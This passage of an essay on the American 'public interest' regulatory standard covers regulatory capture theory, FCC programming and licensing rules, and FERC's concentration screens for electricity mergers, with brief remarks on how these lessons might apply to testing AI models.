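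Moss and Fein dispute this account of the motive. They find that legislators of the 1920s repeatedly warned that a few owners could come to control political debate, and they consider this a reasonable ground for refusing to sell frequencies. The speeches do not prove that this was the motive, since a legislator who wanted power over broadcasters would have given the same ones, as Moss and Fein more or less concede. But the gains of established stations do not prove that Congress acted to benefit them either.

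The treatment of unpopular stations supports Lowi more directly. *Social Media Regulation in the Public Interest* (Samples and Matzko, 2020) describes how the Federal Radio Commission pressured a socialist station in New York and a trade-union station in Chicago. Both stations organised national campaigns, the philosopher John Dewey spoke up for the socialists, and the commissioners at least partly backed down. Robert Shuler, a Los Angeles minister, had about 600,000 regular listeners but no such allies. One of the lawyers against him was Lloyd Nix, a former city prosecutor whom Shuler had helped to force out of office. The commission normally held such hearings in Washington and had its own examiner question the witnesses, but it held Shuler's in Los Angeles and let Nix's side conduct the case.

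Samples and Matzko selected these few cases to argue against similar rules for social media. Still, the stations that mobilised powerful supporters did better than the one that could not, even though the standard did not mention such support.

### The railway regulator changes sides

Regulatory capture happens when influence, information or a shared outlook steers regulation towards the industry's interests and away from the public's. In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), Marver Bernstein described it as the end of a regulatory agency's life cycle. Public anger leads to the creation of an agency, which at first regulates with zeal. The public then loses interest, the agency settles into routine, and in old age it protects the industry it was supposed to control.

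Huntington (1952), in *The Marasmus of the ICC* (marasmus is a wasting disease), had already given a similar account of the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the railway regulator. He assumed that every agency needs political allies to defend its budget and powers. Farmers and merchants angry about freight charges had brought about the ICC's creation in 1887, and it relied on them until the First World War. Farmers then lost political strength, and merchants lost interest because the ICC had ended the worst abuses, so the commissioners turned to the railways for support.

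Huntington documented what the railways and the ICC gained from each other. In 1950 the president proposed nearly identical reorganisations of six commissions, including the ICC. Railway witnesses dominated the hearings, and the Senate rejected the ICC plan by 66 votes to 13 but let the plans for the trade and power commissions stand. Huntington credited the railways with defeating the ICC plan, although the Senate also narrowly rejected the FCC plan on the same day.

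The railways also wanted the government to regulate their new competitors, the truckers. In 1932 the commissioners acknowledged that customers were hardly asking for this. The demand came "chiefly from the railroads", which wanted minimum rather than maximum charges for trucks. The commissioners supported regulation anyway, and Congress enacted it in 1935 over the opposition of the main farm organisations. This is probably Huntington's best evidence, because a minimum price protects competitors and does nothing for customers.

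His evidence on freight rates is less convincing. Taking 1913 as 100, rates were at about 165 in the later 1920s and wholesale prices at about 140. Prices then fell by more than 30% between 1929 and 1932, while rates rose slightly. Huntington called the gap between rates and prices the price of railway support. By 1950, however, the gap had disappeared, with rates at 229.5 and prices at 231.4. Wholesale prices are also a poor guide to railway operating costs. Before 1918 the commissioners had refused most rate increases even as those costs rose, and some later writers thought they had been too hard on the railways. Comparing rates with prices doesn't establish whether the commissioners were wrong to refuse increases before 1918 or to allow higher rates afterwards.

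In the Transportation Act of 1920, Congress had also told the ICC to set rates that would give the railway industry as a whole a fair return on its investment. Commissioners who raised rates after that may have been serving the railways, obeying the law, or both. The ICC also does not fit Bernstein's cycle very well. Courts and railways hampered it for its first two decades, and it was most vigorous from 1906 to about 1917, when it was already 20 to 30 years old.

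### Stigler's mechanism

Huntington explained how one agency strayed from its purpose. Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that regulation usually serves the industry from the start, because the industry obtains its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He thought criticising the ICC for favouring railways made as much sense as criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries. The article became the standard reference on regulatory capture, although it never uses that phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

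Stigler began by listing what the state can do for an industry: pay it a cash subsidy, keep new competitors out, hold back substitute products or fix prices. An industry will often prefer protection to a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms, which take a share of it.

His main example was the limit on oil imports, which made fuel more expensive. He estimated that it cost Americans $5 billion a year and that the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion a year in cash. If, to simplify, 200 million people shared the cost equally and 100 companies shared the benefit equally, each person would lose $25 a year and each company would gain $25 million. The country would be $2.5 billion a year worse off.

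A person who spent a day studying oil policy would give up more than $25 worth of time and have almost no chance of changing the policy, so most people sensibly never look into it. Suppose a consumer group asks everyone for a dollar to fight the quotas. Those who refuse will still get cheaper fuel if the campaign succeeds, so perhaps one person in 100 pays, and the group raises $2 million. If the companies need $10 million for lobbying, each company's share is $100,000. They may also be tempted to let others pay, but a single company could cover the whole bill and still come out $15 million ahead.

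Politicians need votes and money. Few voters will notice a representative who opposes the quotas, but the oil companies will notice and may finance an opponent. Stigler added that a representative who turns down ten large industries gives all ten a reason to finance an opponent. Voters can't punish each bad policy separately, because an election gives them one vote on everything at once.

He did not think industries get everything they want. Politics gives small firms more influence than they would have in a market, official procedures cause expensive delays, and outsiders get a say. For example, the government made railways keep unprofitable lines open because the towns along them objected to closing them.

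### How well the theory did in tests

Stigler's own tests gave mixed results. In one, he examined the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways competed with trucks mainly over short distances, so he expected stricter limits where the average railway haul was short. He also expected looser limits where farmers owned many trucks and where the roads were good. Across 48 states, all three patterns appeared for four-wheel trucks, and the three factors together explained about half the variation in limits. Each extra 100 miles in the average railway haul went with a limit about 2,900 pounds higher. For six-wheel trucks, the three factors explained only a quarter of the variation, and the effect of road quality was too uncertain to rely on.

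The weight limits suggest that railways had influence, but one of the three patterns fits either theory, because a legislature that cared only about the public would also keep heavy trucks off weak roads.

In a second test, Stigler used data on 11 occupations, from barbers to veterinarians, to see whether states licensed an occupation earlier if it was larger or more concentrated in cities. Only nine of the 22 estimated effects were statistically significant, though all nine were in the direction he expected. He admitted that the results were "not robust".

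The evidence that regulators kept out competitors was stronger. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed airlines, had not admitted a new major carrier since 1938. The number of licensed interstate truckers fell for decades while the freight they hauled grew immensely. The ICC defended itself by noting that it approved more than 80% of applications for trucking rights. But as an article hosted by the Cato Institute pointed out, truckers paid huge sums to buy existing rights from one another. They would hardly have done so if equally good rights had been easy to get from the ICC. The approval rate may have been high because applicants asked only for rights they expected to receive.

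Stigler had come to the subject by studying electricity regulation. According to ProMarket (2022), he and Claire Friedland looked for signs that regulation lowered prices for consumers and found none. That result alone does not show capture. According to Chicago Booth, Stigler at first concluded that competition left regulators with little power to affect prices either way, and he gave up this view only gradually.

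Sam Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) made the theory less one-sided. In his model, a politician wants support from both producers and consumers. When a regulated price is low, raising it a little brings the industry nearly as much as it costs consumers. Near the monopoly price, a further increase adds almost nothing to profits but still angers consumers, so the politician keeps the price below that level. Peltzman also expected regulation to favour producers more in a depression and consumers more in a boom. Huntington's freight rates fit this fairly well, since they held up in the 1930s and lost their lead over other prices in the boom after 1945.

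In 1978 Congress deregulated the airlines against the wishes of most of the large ones, which was hard to explain under the stronger theory. If regulation exists because an industry wants it, the airlines should have been able to keep theirs. The economist Alfred Kahn helped oversee the change as chairman of the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that had kept competitors out for 40 years. A retrospective in ProMarket (2021) concludes that two parts of Stigler's theory have lasted, his reasoning about organised interests and his view that the industry's interest weighs heavily in how officials carry out regulation.

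Daniel Carpenter, who studies the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), showed that a regulator can treat large companies favourably without being captured by them. In the model in *Protection without Capture* (2004), an official who approves a dangerous drug damages the agency's reputation, so the official waits until the evidence is good enough. A company with a long record has already supplied some of that evidence, so it gets faster approval even if the official has no wish to favour it. Carpenter's earlier statistical work on several hundred drugs found that the FDA also moved faster on diseases with wealthier patient organisations and more press coverage, a form of political influence that comes in large part from patients.

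In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Carpenter and David Moss therefore asked for more proof than critics had usually given. An accuser should say what policy would have served the public, show that the actual policy departed from it in the industry's favour, and show that the industry intended this and worked for it. They also distinguished strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where the industry has reduced the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. Huntington did well by this test on the railways' intentions and actions, but less well on what freight rates should have been.

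Anyone trying to show that an AI developer has captured a testing body would face the same difficulty. If the body's mandate is vague, the accuser has to supply a standard for what it should have decided before showing that it departed from that standard.

### Why vagueness helps, and when precision does not

Michael Levine and Jennifer Forrence explained how this can protect officials in *Regulatory Capture, Public Interest, and the Public Agenda* (1990). Voters cannot watch every decision, and finding out what an agency has done takes time and money. Levine and Forrence called the resulting freedom "slack". An official may use this slack to help an industry or to pursue an honest idea of the public good that voters have not thought about. Slack shrinks when a scandal or campaign draws public attention to the subject, which helps explain how Congress could deregulate the airlines.

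A vague standard gives officials more slack because it makes their decisions harder to check. If the law allows a model to assist with at most 2% of test requests for help with serious crimes, a journalist who obtains the results can see whether an official excused a developer that exceeded the limit. But if the law requires only that release "serves the public", the journalist has to reconstruct the official's whole judgment, and the official can nearly always point to some benefit. Unlike most other people, the developer has staff who follow every step and can protest at once.

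But a precise rule can serve an industry just as well. In the 1930s Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a load of 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railway stations, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. Any official with a scale and a map could apply this rule and get the same answer. The number of stations a truck served had no plausible connection with road damage, but the lower limit held back the trucks that could compete with the railway by carrying goods between stations.

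The oil quotas were also exact. The smallest refineries received import rights equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed and the largest received 3.8%, with seven steps in between. Officials had almost no discretion to abuse, because the refiners had already won their shares when the government drew up the schedule.

So a rule's precision mainly affects when an industry has to exert its influence. Under a broad standard, the industry can try to influence each decision for years, mostly out of public view. Under an exact rule, it has to win while officials are drafting, when opponents have a text to read and a reason to take part. Exact rules are therefore probably better where opponents are organised. But where only the industry understands the subject, as may be true of some tests of AI models, it can write the threshold itself, and officials will then apply it faithfully for as long as the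 rule lasts.

### The case for breadth

Courts have defended broad standards for more than a century. Short notes that they have tied the phrase "public interest" to each statute's purposes, and have argued that it is no vaguer than other legal terms such as "just and reasonable" and that complicated subjects need expert regulators with room to adapt. Justice Frankfurter called the phrase a "supple instrument".

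Railway mergers show what can go wrong when a law leaves too little room for judgment. In 1933 Congress required the ICC to judge each merger partly by whether it advanced a master plan for combining the country's railways, a much more specific test than the 1920 law had set. Within a few years people regarded the plan as a failure. In 1940 Congress replaced it with four things to consider: adequate service, the effect of including or leaving out other railways in the area, the fixed charges that would result, and the interests of employees. It added competition in 1980. Congress kept the phrase "public interest" in the law throughout and revised the guidance around it as it learned from experience.

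A broad standard can also get a law passed when legislators cannot agree on details, as the history of the Radio Act suggests. Lowi would have called this the problem, since the people left out of the later bargaining may have been better off if Congress had fought over the details openly. But if the alternative was no law at all, they may have been worse off without the broad standard, depending on how much harm the industry would have done in the meantime.

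The remaining argument for a broad standard is that it lets officials deal with harms nobody foresaw. They have sometimes done so, as when the FCC banned restrictive network contracts that the Radio Act never mentioned. Short's results suggest that this is uncommon, at least in merger and water cases. Agencies rarely considered community values unless a statute required it, and the federal agencies gave fairly little weight even to values named in a statute. California's water board paid much more attention to the environment than its federal counterparts did, but the state legislature had written far more such values into its laws.

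One of the exceptions comes from a California water decision of 1929. The officials explained why the state should not give a river's water to whoever took it first. Under that system, they wrote, the first person to think of using the water would have to "physically defeat all later comers". No statute required the officials to prevent fights over water, but they counted doing so as part of the public interest.

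## Counting programmes, then deregulating, 1966 to 2019

Until 1966, television viewers had no right to oppose a station's licence. The FCC heard formal objections only from people who claimed economic injury or electrical interference, so a company that competed with a station's owner in selling appliances could object. Viewers are the kind of large, scattered group that Stigler expected to lose out to a regulated industry.

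This changed because of WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi. Black people made up almost 45% of the population in its main service area. According to a 1955 complaint, the station deliberately cut off a network programme on race relations and showed a sign reading "Sorry, Cable Trouble". Later complaints alleged that it broadcast arguments for segregation and refused to give opponents time to answer. If so, it was violating the fairness doctrine, a 1949 FCC policy that required stations to cover controversial public issues and give opposing views a reasonable chance to be heard.

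When WLBT applied to renew its licence in 1964, the communications office of the United Church of Christ, a Protestant denomination, petitioned against the renewal together with local civil rights leaders. They had monitored a typical week of the station's programmes. The FCC refused to let them take part, held no hearing, and renewed the licence for one year on condition that the station improve.

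The federal appeals court in Washington reversed this decision in *Office of Communication of United Church of Christ v. FCC* (1966). Judge Warren Burger reasoned that the FCC could not monitor thousands of stations and that rival broadcasters might not want to complain about each other, so listeners might be the only people willing to object. The FCC therefore had to let some responsible representatives of the audience take part. It also had to hold a hearing, because it had renewed WLBT's licence in the hope that the station would improve, without finding that renewal would serve the public.

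The FCC then held a hearing but put the burden of proof on the challengers. It decided that they had not met it and renewed the licence for the full three years. In 1969, Chamberlin recounts, the court ruled that the burden belonged to the station and ordered the FCC to vacate the licence.

Petitions multiplied after that. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted them in *Selected FCC Regulatory Policies* (1979). The FCC's renewals division handled an average of three petitions and objections a year from 1967 to 1969, and 56 a year from 1970 to 1977. But about 90% of the alleged violations never reached a hearing, because the FCC dismissed them or the challengers withdrew them. By the end of 1973, no petition about a station's programmes had led to a hearing.

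Challengers had to show that a station's programmes could not reasonably meet the community's needs, but the FCC would not tell them how much programming was enough. Its chairman, Dean Burch, admitted in a 1973 speech that nobody in the room, himself included, could state the guidelines for renewal.

The right to object still gave citizen groups leverage, because defending a licence could cost a station from $100,000 to $1.5 million. Of 527 station managers GAO surveyed, 24 had signed agreements with citizen groups, mostly to avoid or settle a petition. One owner promised to give up either a television station or a newspaper in the same town, and to pay for scholarships for women in broadcasting, which the FCC could not have required. This was the sort of bargaining Lowi had criticised, although it now included groups previously left out.

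### The percentage guidelines

In the late 1960s, FCC commissioners Kenneth Cox and Nicholas Johnson dissented when the agency renewed the licences of stations that planned to give less than 5% of their airtime to news, 1% to public affairs or 5% to other informational programmes. In 1967 they reviewed 265 renewals in Indiana, Kentucky and Tennessee. Johnson counted 12 stations with too little news and Cox counted 14, so even a numerical threshold needed an agreed method of counting.

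The FCC finally adopted numbers in 1973, but only as instructions to its own staff. Its order, *Amendment of Part O of the Commission's Rules* (1973), listed the applications that the head of the Broadcast Bureau had to send to the commissioners and let him decide the rest. Such a number is called a processing guideline, and staff can approve an applicant who meets it without full review by the commissioners.

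| Type of station | Minimum share of airtime for staff approval |
|---|---|
| AM radio | 8% non-entertainment |
| FM radio | 6% non-entertainment |
| Television | 10% non-entertainment and, from 1976, 5% news and public affairs and 5% local programmes |

The television figures applied from 6 a.m. to midnight, but not to independent stations on the less profitable UHF channels. A station that broadcast for all 18 hours needed 108 minutes of non-entertainment programming a day, including 54 minutes of news and public affairs. A newscast that the station produced itself counted towards all three minimums.

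Staff used definitions that classed farming, religious and educational programmes as non-entertainment, and quiz shows and live sport as entertainment. Stations also had to report what they had broadcast on seven days that the FCC picked at random, which made it harder to improve their schedules just for the report. Staff had to refer an application to the commissioners if someone had filed a proper petition against it, or if a television station planned more than 16 minutes of advertising an hour.

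Nearly every station met the minimum for non-entertainment programming. Of 226 television stations that GAO sampled, half proposed more than 19.6%, almost twice the 10% minimum, and only 3.1% proposed less than the minimum. None of 300 AM stations fell short, and 6% of 317 FM stations did. The guidelines may have influenced stations before they submitted their applications, even though the minimums look too low to have mattered. A former commissioner told GAO that stations had gradually raised their percentages in response to an earlier, informal minimum of 5%.

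A station below the minimum could still get its licence if it gave a good reason, such as weak finances. One FM station that played "Beautiful Music" proposed 2.9% and argued that the FCC should care about quality instead of a "magic" percentage. The commissioners found that the station had promised a weekend public affairs programme at 7:30 in the morning but had aired it between 4:30 and 6:00. In March 1978 they ordered a hearing. A week later the station raised its proposal to 6.2% and complained that the FCC had laid "land mines" by never warning that a low figure could lead to a hearing. It eventually got a one-year renewal.

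The station had a point, because the guideline specified exactly who would review an application, but below 6% the commissioners judged the case much as they always had. This was the only hearing the guidelines had triggered by the time of GAO's review.

### Numbers the FCC would not adopt

The FCC also considered using percentages to decide whether a television station's owner should keep its licence when a rival applied for it. In *Formulation of Policies Relating to the Broadcast Renewal Applicant* (1971), it proposed that "substantial service" would require 10 to 15% local programmes, 3 to 5% public affairs, and 8 to 10% news for a station affiliated with a network. The figures would create only a presumption. An owner who fell short could argue that its programmes were exceptionally good, and a rival could argue that an owner who met the figures had filled the time with trivial subjects,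 as in the FCC's example of a station that covered only "issues like canoe safety".

In 1977 the commission dropped the idea as "a simplistic, superficial approach". It expected rivals to fight over where in each range a station belonged, and it feared some stations would lower the quality of their programmes to make more of them. These worries were reasonable, but the alternative was not working well either. In a 1978 contest, four commissioners thought the existing owner's programme record deserved a major advantage. The other three, with the same information, found it mediocre to average and thought it deserved a substantial demerit.

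GAO favored numerical minimums and suggested setting different ones for different kinds of station. In its sample of 250 television stations, six characteristics, chiefly whether the station belonged to a network, explained 59% of the variation in how much news it carried. They explained only 15% of the variation in public affairs programming, so GAO thought a single minimum would have to apply to all stations in that category.

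### Leaving it to the market

In September 1979, a few months after GAO's recommendation, the FCC proposed in *Deregulation of Radio* to relax or abolish the radio guidelines. It abolished them in 1981, together with its limits on advertising, the requirement to keep programme logs, and the formal surveys of community needs that had grown out of its 1960 programming statement. The FCC acknowledged that this would "remove the illusory comfort of a specific, quantitative guideline" (quoted in Krasnow and Goodman). It made similar changes for commercial television in 1984.

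The FCC cited the flexibility of the public-interest standard to justify the change, as it had for much of the earlier regulation. Mark Fowler, who became chairman in 1981, wanted the FCC to defer as far as possible to broadcasters' judgement about how to compete for an audience. The argument was that a station that ignored what people wanted would lose them to another station. But advertisers paid for most broadcasting, and they usually paid by audience size, so a programme that a few people valued highly could lose its place to one that many people mildly liked.

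The FCC also stopped collecting much of the evidence it would have needed to check on stations. It introduced a licence renewal form with no questions about programmes, so short that people called it the "postcard". An appeals court approved the form in 1983. Listeners could still file petitions, but they would have to do more of the monitoring themselves.

The Supreme Court had meanwhile accepted the market argument for station formats. In the 1970s the appeals court in Washington had required the FCC to hold a hearing before a station dropped a format, such as classical music, if many listeners protested and the format was unique in the area and financially viable. The FCC wanted to leave formats to the market because it thought competition would produce a better variety than hearings would. The Court upheld this policy by seven votes to two in *FCC v. WNCN Listeners Guild* (1981). Justice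 Thurgood Marshall dissented, arguing that the FCC had to leave itself some way to consider exceptional cases.

The ruling covered entertainment formats, not news or public affairs. It made decisions about formats highly predictable because staff no longer reviewed whether a town needed classical music more than rock.

### Radio after the fairness doctrine

The fairness doctrine lasted a few years longer. The FCC had never put a number on the "reasonable" amount of time a station had to give public issues, or on a reasonable opportunity to reply. In 1987 the FCC abolished it after concluding that the doctrine made stations avoid controversy. A station that never discussed abortion, for example, would probably get no demands for reply time, even though it was neglecting its duty to cover public issues. An appeals court upheld the abolition in 1989 without deciding whether the doctrine was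 unconstitutional.

Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa tested the FCC's reasoning in *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?* (1997), using data on the formats of American radio stations from 1975 to 1995. If the doctrine had discouraged discussion, news and talk should have increased after it ended. The share of AM stations with an informational format did rise, from about 7% in 1987 to about 28% in 1995.

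The timing fits, but radio was also changing in other ways. Music listeners had been moving to FM, which sounded better, so AM stations needed something else to broadcast, and satellites had made it cheap to distribute a national talk show. Format labels also don't show whether a station's programmes were balanced. The study would count a station that broadcast one-sided political talk all day as a gain in information, although the doctrine's second requirement was meant to prevent such one-sidedness. The study is decent evidence that the doctrine had not been increasing the amount of talk on the radio, but it provides no evidence about whether listeners heard both sides.

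### Three hours a week for children

Regulation of children's television moved from deregulation back to a numerical standard. In 1987 an appeals court found that the FCC had not adequately explained why it had dropped its limits on advertising to children. Congress restored limits in the Children's Television Act of 1990 and told the FCC to consider, when renewing a station's licence, whether it had served children's "educational and informational needs". The Act did not specify how much programming that required or what counted as educational, and some stations listed the space-age cartoon *The Jetsons* as educational.

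In 1996 the FCC defined a "core" educational programme. A significant purpose of the programme had to be educating children aged 16 and under. It also had to last at least 30 minutes and air weekly at a regular time between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m. The station had to record the programme's educational objective and target age group in writing. FCC staff could approve this part of a station's licence renewal if the station averaged three hours of core programmes a week, or somewhat less if it made up the difference with specials, short items and the like. Other cases went to the commissioners.

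Stations had to file quarterly reports and label the programmes on air, so a parent with a television guide could check most of the definition, but not the "significant purpose" requirement, which expressed the value Congress cared about. The FCC did not want to judge scripts and ordinarily relied on the station's good faith.

Stations owned by Univision, the country's largest Spanish-language network, met their three hours partly with *Cómplices al Rescate*, a soap opera about twin girls who trade places. The United Church of Christ's communications office, which had also challenged WLBT, was among those who objected. In 2007 Univision agreed to pay $24 million to settle the matter, when it needed the FCC's approval for its sale to new owners.

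The definition had some force, at least in an extreme case when outsiders were watching. But the quarterly reports had not stopped the practice, because a soap opera fills a half-hour slot as well as a science programme does. The settlement also left open how much teaching a less blatant programme needed.

In 2019 the FCC made the guideline considerably easier to meet, arguing that children now had cable channels and online video. A station could meet the new version with 156 hours a year, which is still three hours a week, but up to 52 of those hours could be specials or short items instead of regular weekly programmes. Programmes now counted from 6 a.m., and a station could move up to 13 hours a quarter to a secondary digital channel.

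### From hearings to auctions

In 1979, GAO recommended that Congress replace comparative hearings with a lottery or an auction. It found that the hearings rarely threatened existing owners, only one of whom had ever lost a licence to a challenger. In 1997, Congress required auctions for most new commercial stations.

*Broadcast License Auctions and the Demise of Public Interest Regulation* (Zlotlow, 2004) shows why auctions are appealing. Anyone can verify the highest bid, and the public gets paid for something it used to give away. Auctions also leave less room for favours. Under the old system, no newspaper that had supported Adlai Stevenson, the losing presidential candidate in 1952, won a television licence in a contested hearing.

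But a bid measures what a station is worth to its owner, which may have little to do with its service to listeners. Zlotlow also feared that auctions would weaken regulation after the sale. If a buyer's licence counted as property under the Constitution, the government might have to pay compensation for revoking it, and without a credible threat of revocation the FCC could hardly enforce rules about programmes. Older stations would then demand equal treatment. This was a legal prediction, and the Univision settlement three years later suggests that the FCC still had leverage over existing stations.

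One of the old public-interest factors, the spread of media control, survived as a bidding discount. Bidders who owned no other media paid 35% less than they had bid, and those with up to three other outlets could get 25% off. The FCC's 1965 policy had ranked this factor but had not given it a monetary value.

Congress exempted noncommercial educational stations from the auctions, so the FCC still had to choose among those applicants on their merits. In 2000 it adopted a points system in which the applicant with the highest total wins: three points for an established local organisation, two for owning no other station that served the same area, two for certain statewide networks, and up to two for reaching more land and people.

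## Energy and finance regulators narrow the phrase, 1974 to 2026

The FCC had rules about whom broadcasters hired as well as what they broadcast. In 1972 the NAACP (a civil rights organisation) and several other groups asked the Federal Power Commission (FPC) for a similar hiring rule. The FPC regulated electricity and natural gas sold across state lines, under laws that repeatedly referred to the public interest. The proposed rule would have required power and gas companies to adopt affirmative action programmes and let anyone who believed a company had discriminated against them complain to the FPC. The FPC refused because it saw too little connection between hiring and its job of economic regulation.

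In *National Association for the Advancement of Colored People v. Federal Power Commission* (1976), the Supreme Court agreed that the FPC had no power to adopt the rule. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that ending discrimination was clearly an important national goal and that Congress could have given the FPC this task, but the question was whether it had. Citing *New York Central Securities* and *NBC*, he applied the principle that "public interest" takes its meaning from the purposes of the law that uses it. The main purpose of the power and gas laws was plentiful energy at reasonable prices, and nobody had found any sign that Congress also meant them to address employment discrimination.

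The FCC's hiring rules survived the same reasoning. Stewart noted that the FCC had to ensure that programmes fairly reflected the tastes and viewpoints of minority groups, and that hiring could affect whether they did. The FCC could therefore regulate hiring under the same phrase that gave another agency no power to do so.

The Court left the FPC one way to take discrimination into account. The FPC had to keep companies from charging customers for unnecessary costs, and discrimination can create such costs. Suppose a utility illegally rejects an electrician, pays someone else $50,000 to do the job, and then has to pay the electrician $50,000 in back pay. It has paid twice for the same work, so the FPC should let it recover only one of those payments from customers.

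An appeals court had listed six costs of this kind, the last three being strikes and boycotts, the loss of potential workers, and the inefficiency of demoralised employees. The Supreme Court told the FPC to disallow costs that a court or responsible agency had quantified or could quantify, but it did not endorse the whole list. Justice Lewis Powell added that nobody could measure the last three without speculation.

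This gave officials a usable test for leaving a consideration out. They could ask whether it served the law's purposes and, if it concerned costs, whether anyone could quantify it. The test helped much less with considerations that clearly belonged, such as how much extra customers should pay for a more reliable supply. The Court also said in a footnote that the FPC could consider conservation, environmental and antitrust questions. The outcome of later disputes over gas pipelines depended on how far the environmental part of that power went.

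### What courts now do with a broad mandate

The Supreme Court applied similar reasoning in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* to a clause that looks almost unlimited. The telephone-subsidy law allows the FCC to add principles it finds "necessary and appropriate" to protect the public interest. The challengers argued that the FCC could use this clause to rewrite its own authority. The majority disagreed because the law requires any new principle to be consistent with the rest of the Act, so the FCC cannot use one to change who may receive subsidies. The majority also read the word "sufficient" to mean that the FCC must raise enough money for the programme and may not raise more.

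The challengers also objected to a private company calculating the figures for the telephone fund. The majority allowed it because the FCC can revise the figures and makes the final decision. A government could probably use the same arrangement to have private bodies test AI models, as long as an agency made the final decision.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what an ambiguous law means. Since the 1984 *Chevron* decision, judges had accepted an agency's reading if it was reasonable. Congress can still give an agency discretion, but judges set the limits of that discretion and check that the agency reasoned properly within them.

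Courts have mostly let agencies weigh public-interest factors, and that probably won't change. But a new administration may find it harder to add or remove a factor, because judges will decide for themselves which factors the law makes relevant.

Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, suggests that this shift helps explain why the Court kept the lenient intelligible-principle test in 2025. Judges no longer defer to agencies under *Chevron* and now expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency decides a question of great economic and political importance. With those limits in place, the justices had less reason to adopt a stricter constitutional test, and no one had found a workable one.

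### Three factors for electricity mergers

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) replaced the FPC in 1977. By law it must approve a merger of electric utilities if it finds the merger "consistent with the public interest". In 1966 the FPC had listed six factors for judging this: competition, costs and rates, the purchase price, whether the buyer had coerced the seller, the effect on state and federal regulation, and the accounting treatment.

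Thirty years later, utilities were merging more often and had begun competing to sell power over one another's lines. In *A New FERC Policy for Electric Utility Mergers?*, Moot (1996) described "significant confusion and debate" about how FERC judged the two main issues, competition and rates.

FERC's *Inquiry Concerning the Commission's Merger Policy Under the Federal Power Act* (1996) cut the list to three factors: the effects on competition, rates and regulation. Part of this was reorganization, as FERC moved coercion under competition and the purchase price under rates, and made proper accounting a requirement for every merger. FERC made a larger change to what applicants had to prove.

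On rates, applicants and their opponents had been disputing each other's estimates of a merger's future costs and savings. FERC stopped asking for these estimates and instead required applicants to offer their wholesale customers protection, such as a rate freeze, a promise to shield them from any increase the merger caused, or a chance to end their contracts and buy elsewhere. An official can check whether a company has promised to freeze its rates much more easily than whether a merger will save $200 million over ten years.

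FERC handled the effect on regulation in much the same way. If a merger would have moved oversight of dealings between sister companies to the securities regulator, the applicants could either promise to keep following FERC's policies or go to a hearing.

That left competition as the main factor that needed a close look at the facts. FERC adopted a screen for it, a standard calculation that applicants perform themselves. They identify the products they sell, the customers the merger could affect, and the suppliers that could serve those customers, then calculate how concentrated the market is. If the merger passes, FERC presumes that it raises no market-power problem and normally holds no hearing on competition. Opponents can still challenge the data or the method, but a general claim of harm is not enough.

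FERC adopted all this as a policy statement to keep the freedom to depart from it. It thought deciding case by case would give applicants too little guidance, and a binding rule would be too rigid while the industry was changing so fast. It also aimed to issue an initial order within 60 to 90 days after comments closed and, in most cases that needed a hearing, a final decision within 12 to 15 months of a complete application.

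Several groups wanted FERC to add to its list of three. One asked it to weigh environmental harm, and FERC answered that most mergers cause none. Representatives of poor households argued that the public interest included electricity service for everyone, and FERC replied that this was more properly the states' concern. It did keep the right to consider matters outside the list.

### Calculating concentration

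The screen uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage market share. FERC's *Analysis of Horizontal Market Power under the Federal Power Act* (2011) gives the example of a market of five companies with 20% each, which scores 5 × 400 = 2,000. A monopoly scores 10,000. FERC took its thresholds from the federal antitrust agencies' 1992 guidelines.

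| Index after the merger | Increase caused by the merger | How FERC treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 | Any | Harm unlikely |
| 1,000 to 1,800 | More than 100 | May raise significant concerns |
| Above 1,800 | More than 50 | May raise significant concerns |
| Above 1,800 | More than 100 | Presumed to create or increase market power |

Suppose six companies supply a region, with shares of 30%, 25%, 20%, 15%, 6% and 4%. The index is 900 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 36 + 16 = 2,202. If the largest company buys the smallest, the square of their combined 34% share is 1,156, while their separate squares added up to 916. The index therefore rises by 240 to 2,442, and FERC presumes harm. If the 6% company buys the smallest instead, the index rises by only 48, and the merger passes even though the market is highly concentrated.

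Two analysts who start with the same market shares will always get the same answer, but they may calculate different shares. FERC counts a supplier as part of the market if it can deliver power for no more than 5% above the competitive price, and counts its capacity only up to the amount the transmission lines can carry. If the competitive price is 2.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, any supplier that can deliver for 2.31 cents or less counts. Suppose ten distant generators can deliver for 2.25 cents and together have as much capacity as the original six. Including them gives each one 5% of the enlarged market and halves the original shares. The index before the merger is then about 801, and the largest company's purchase of the smallest raises it to about 861, well within the safe zone.

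If another analyst estimates the competitive price at 2.1 cents, the limit falls to about 2.21 cents. The ten generators drop out, and the same merger fails.

Something like this seems to have happened in practice. The American Antitrust Institute, an advocacy group, reviewed analyses that companies had filed with FERC between 1997 and 2004. It found that results for the same market varied widely, even when the same experts had done the work, according to FERC's *Analysis of Horizontal Market Power under the Federal Power Act* (2012). Some of that variation may reflect real changes in the market over those seven years, but it is still a reason for caution about any test in which the applicant chooses the inputs.

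The 2012 order followed a review that FERC opened because the antitrust agencies had relaxed their thresholds. Since 2010 the agencies had called a market highly concentrated only above 2,500, and presumed harm only if the index also rose by more than 200. By that standard, the merger that scored 2,442 would still have raised concerns, but not a presumption of harm. FERC kept the 1992 numbers. It reasoned that a screen used to clear harmless mergers quickly should be strict, especially for electricity. Commenters had pointed out that customers can't easily store power or replace it with something else. In 2023 the antitrust agencies returned their threshold for a highly concentrated market to 1,800.

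A merger that fails the screen can still win approval. In 2010 FERC approved a FirstEnergy merger with three screen failures, because the failures occurred at off-peak times when the companies' market share was fairly low. In 2006 it approved a National Grid deal despite screen failures, because the companies had already committed their power to customers and could not hold it back to raise prices.

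### The screen in recent mergers

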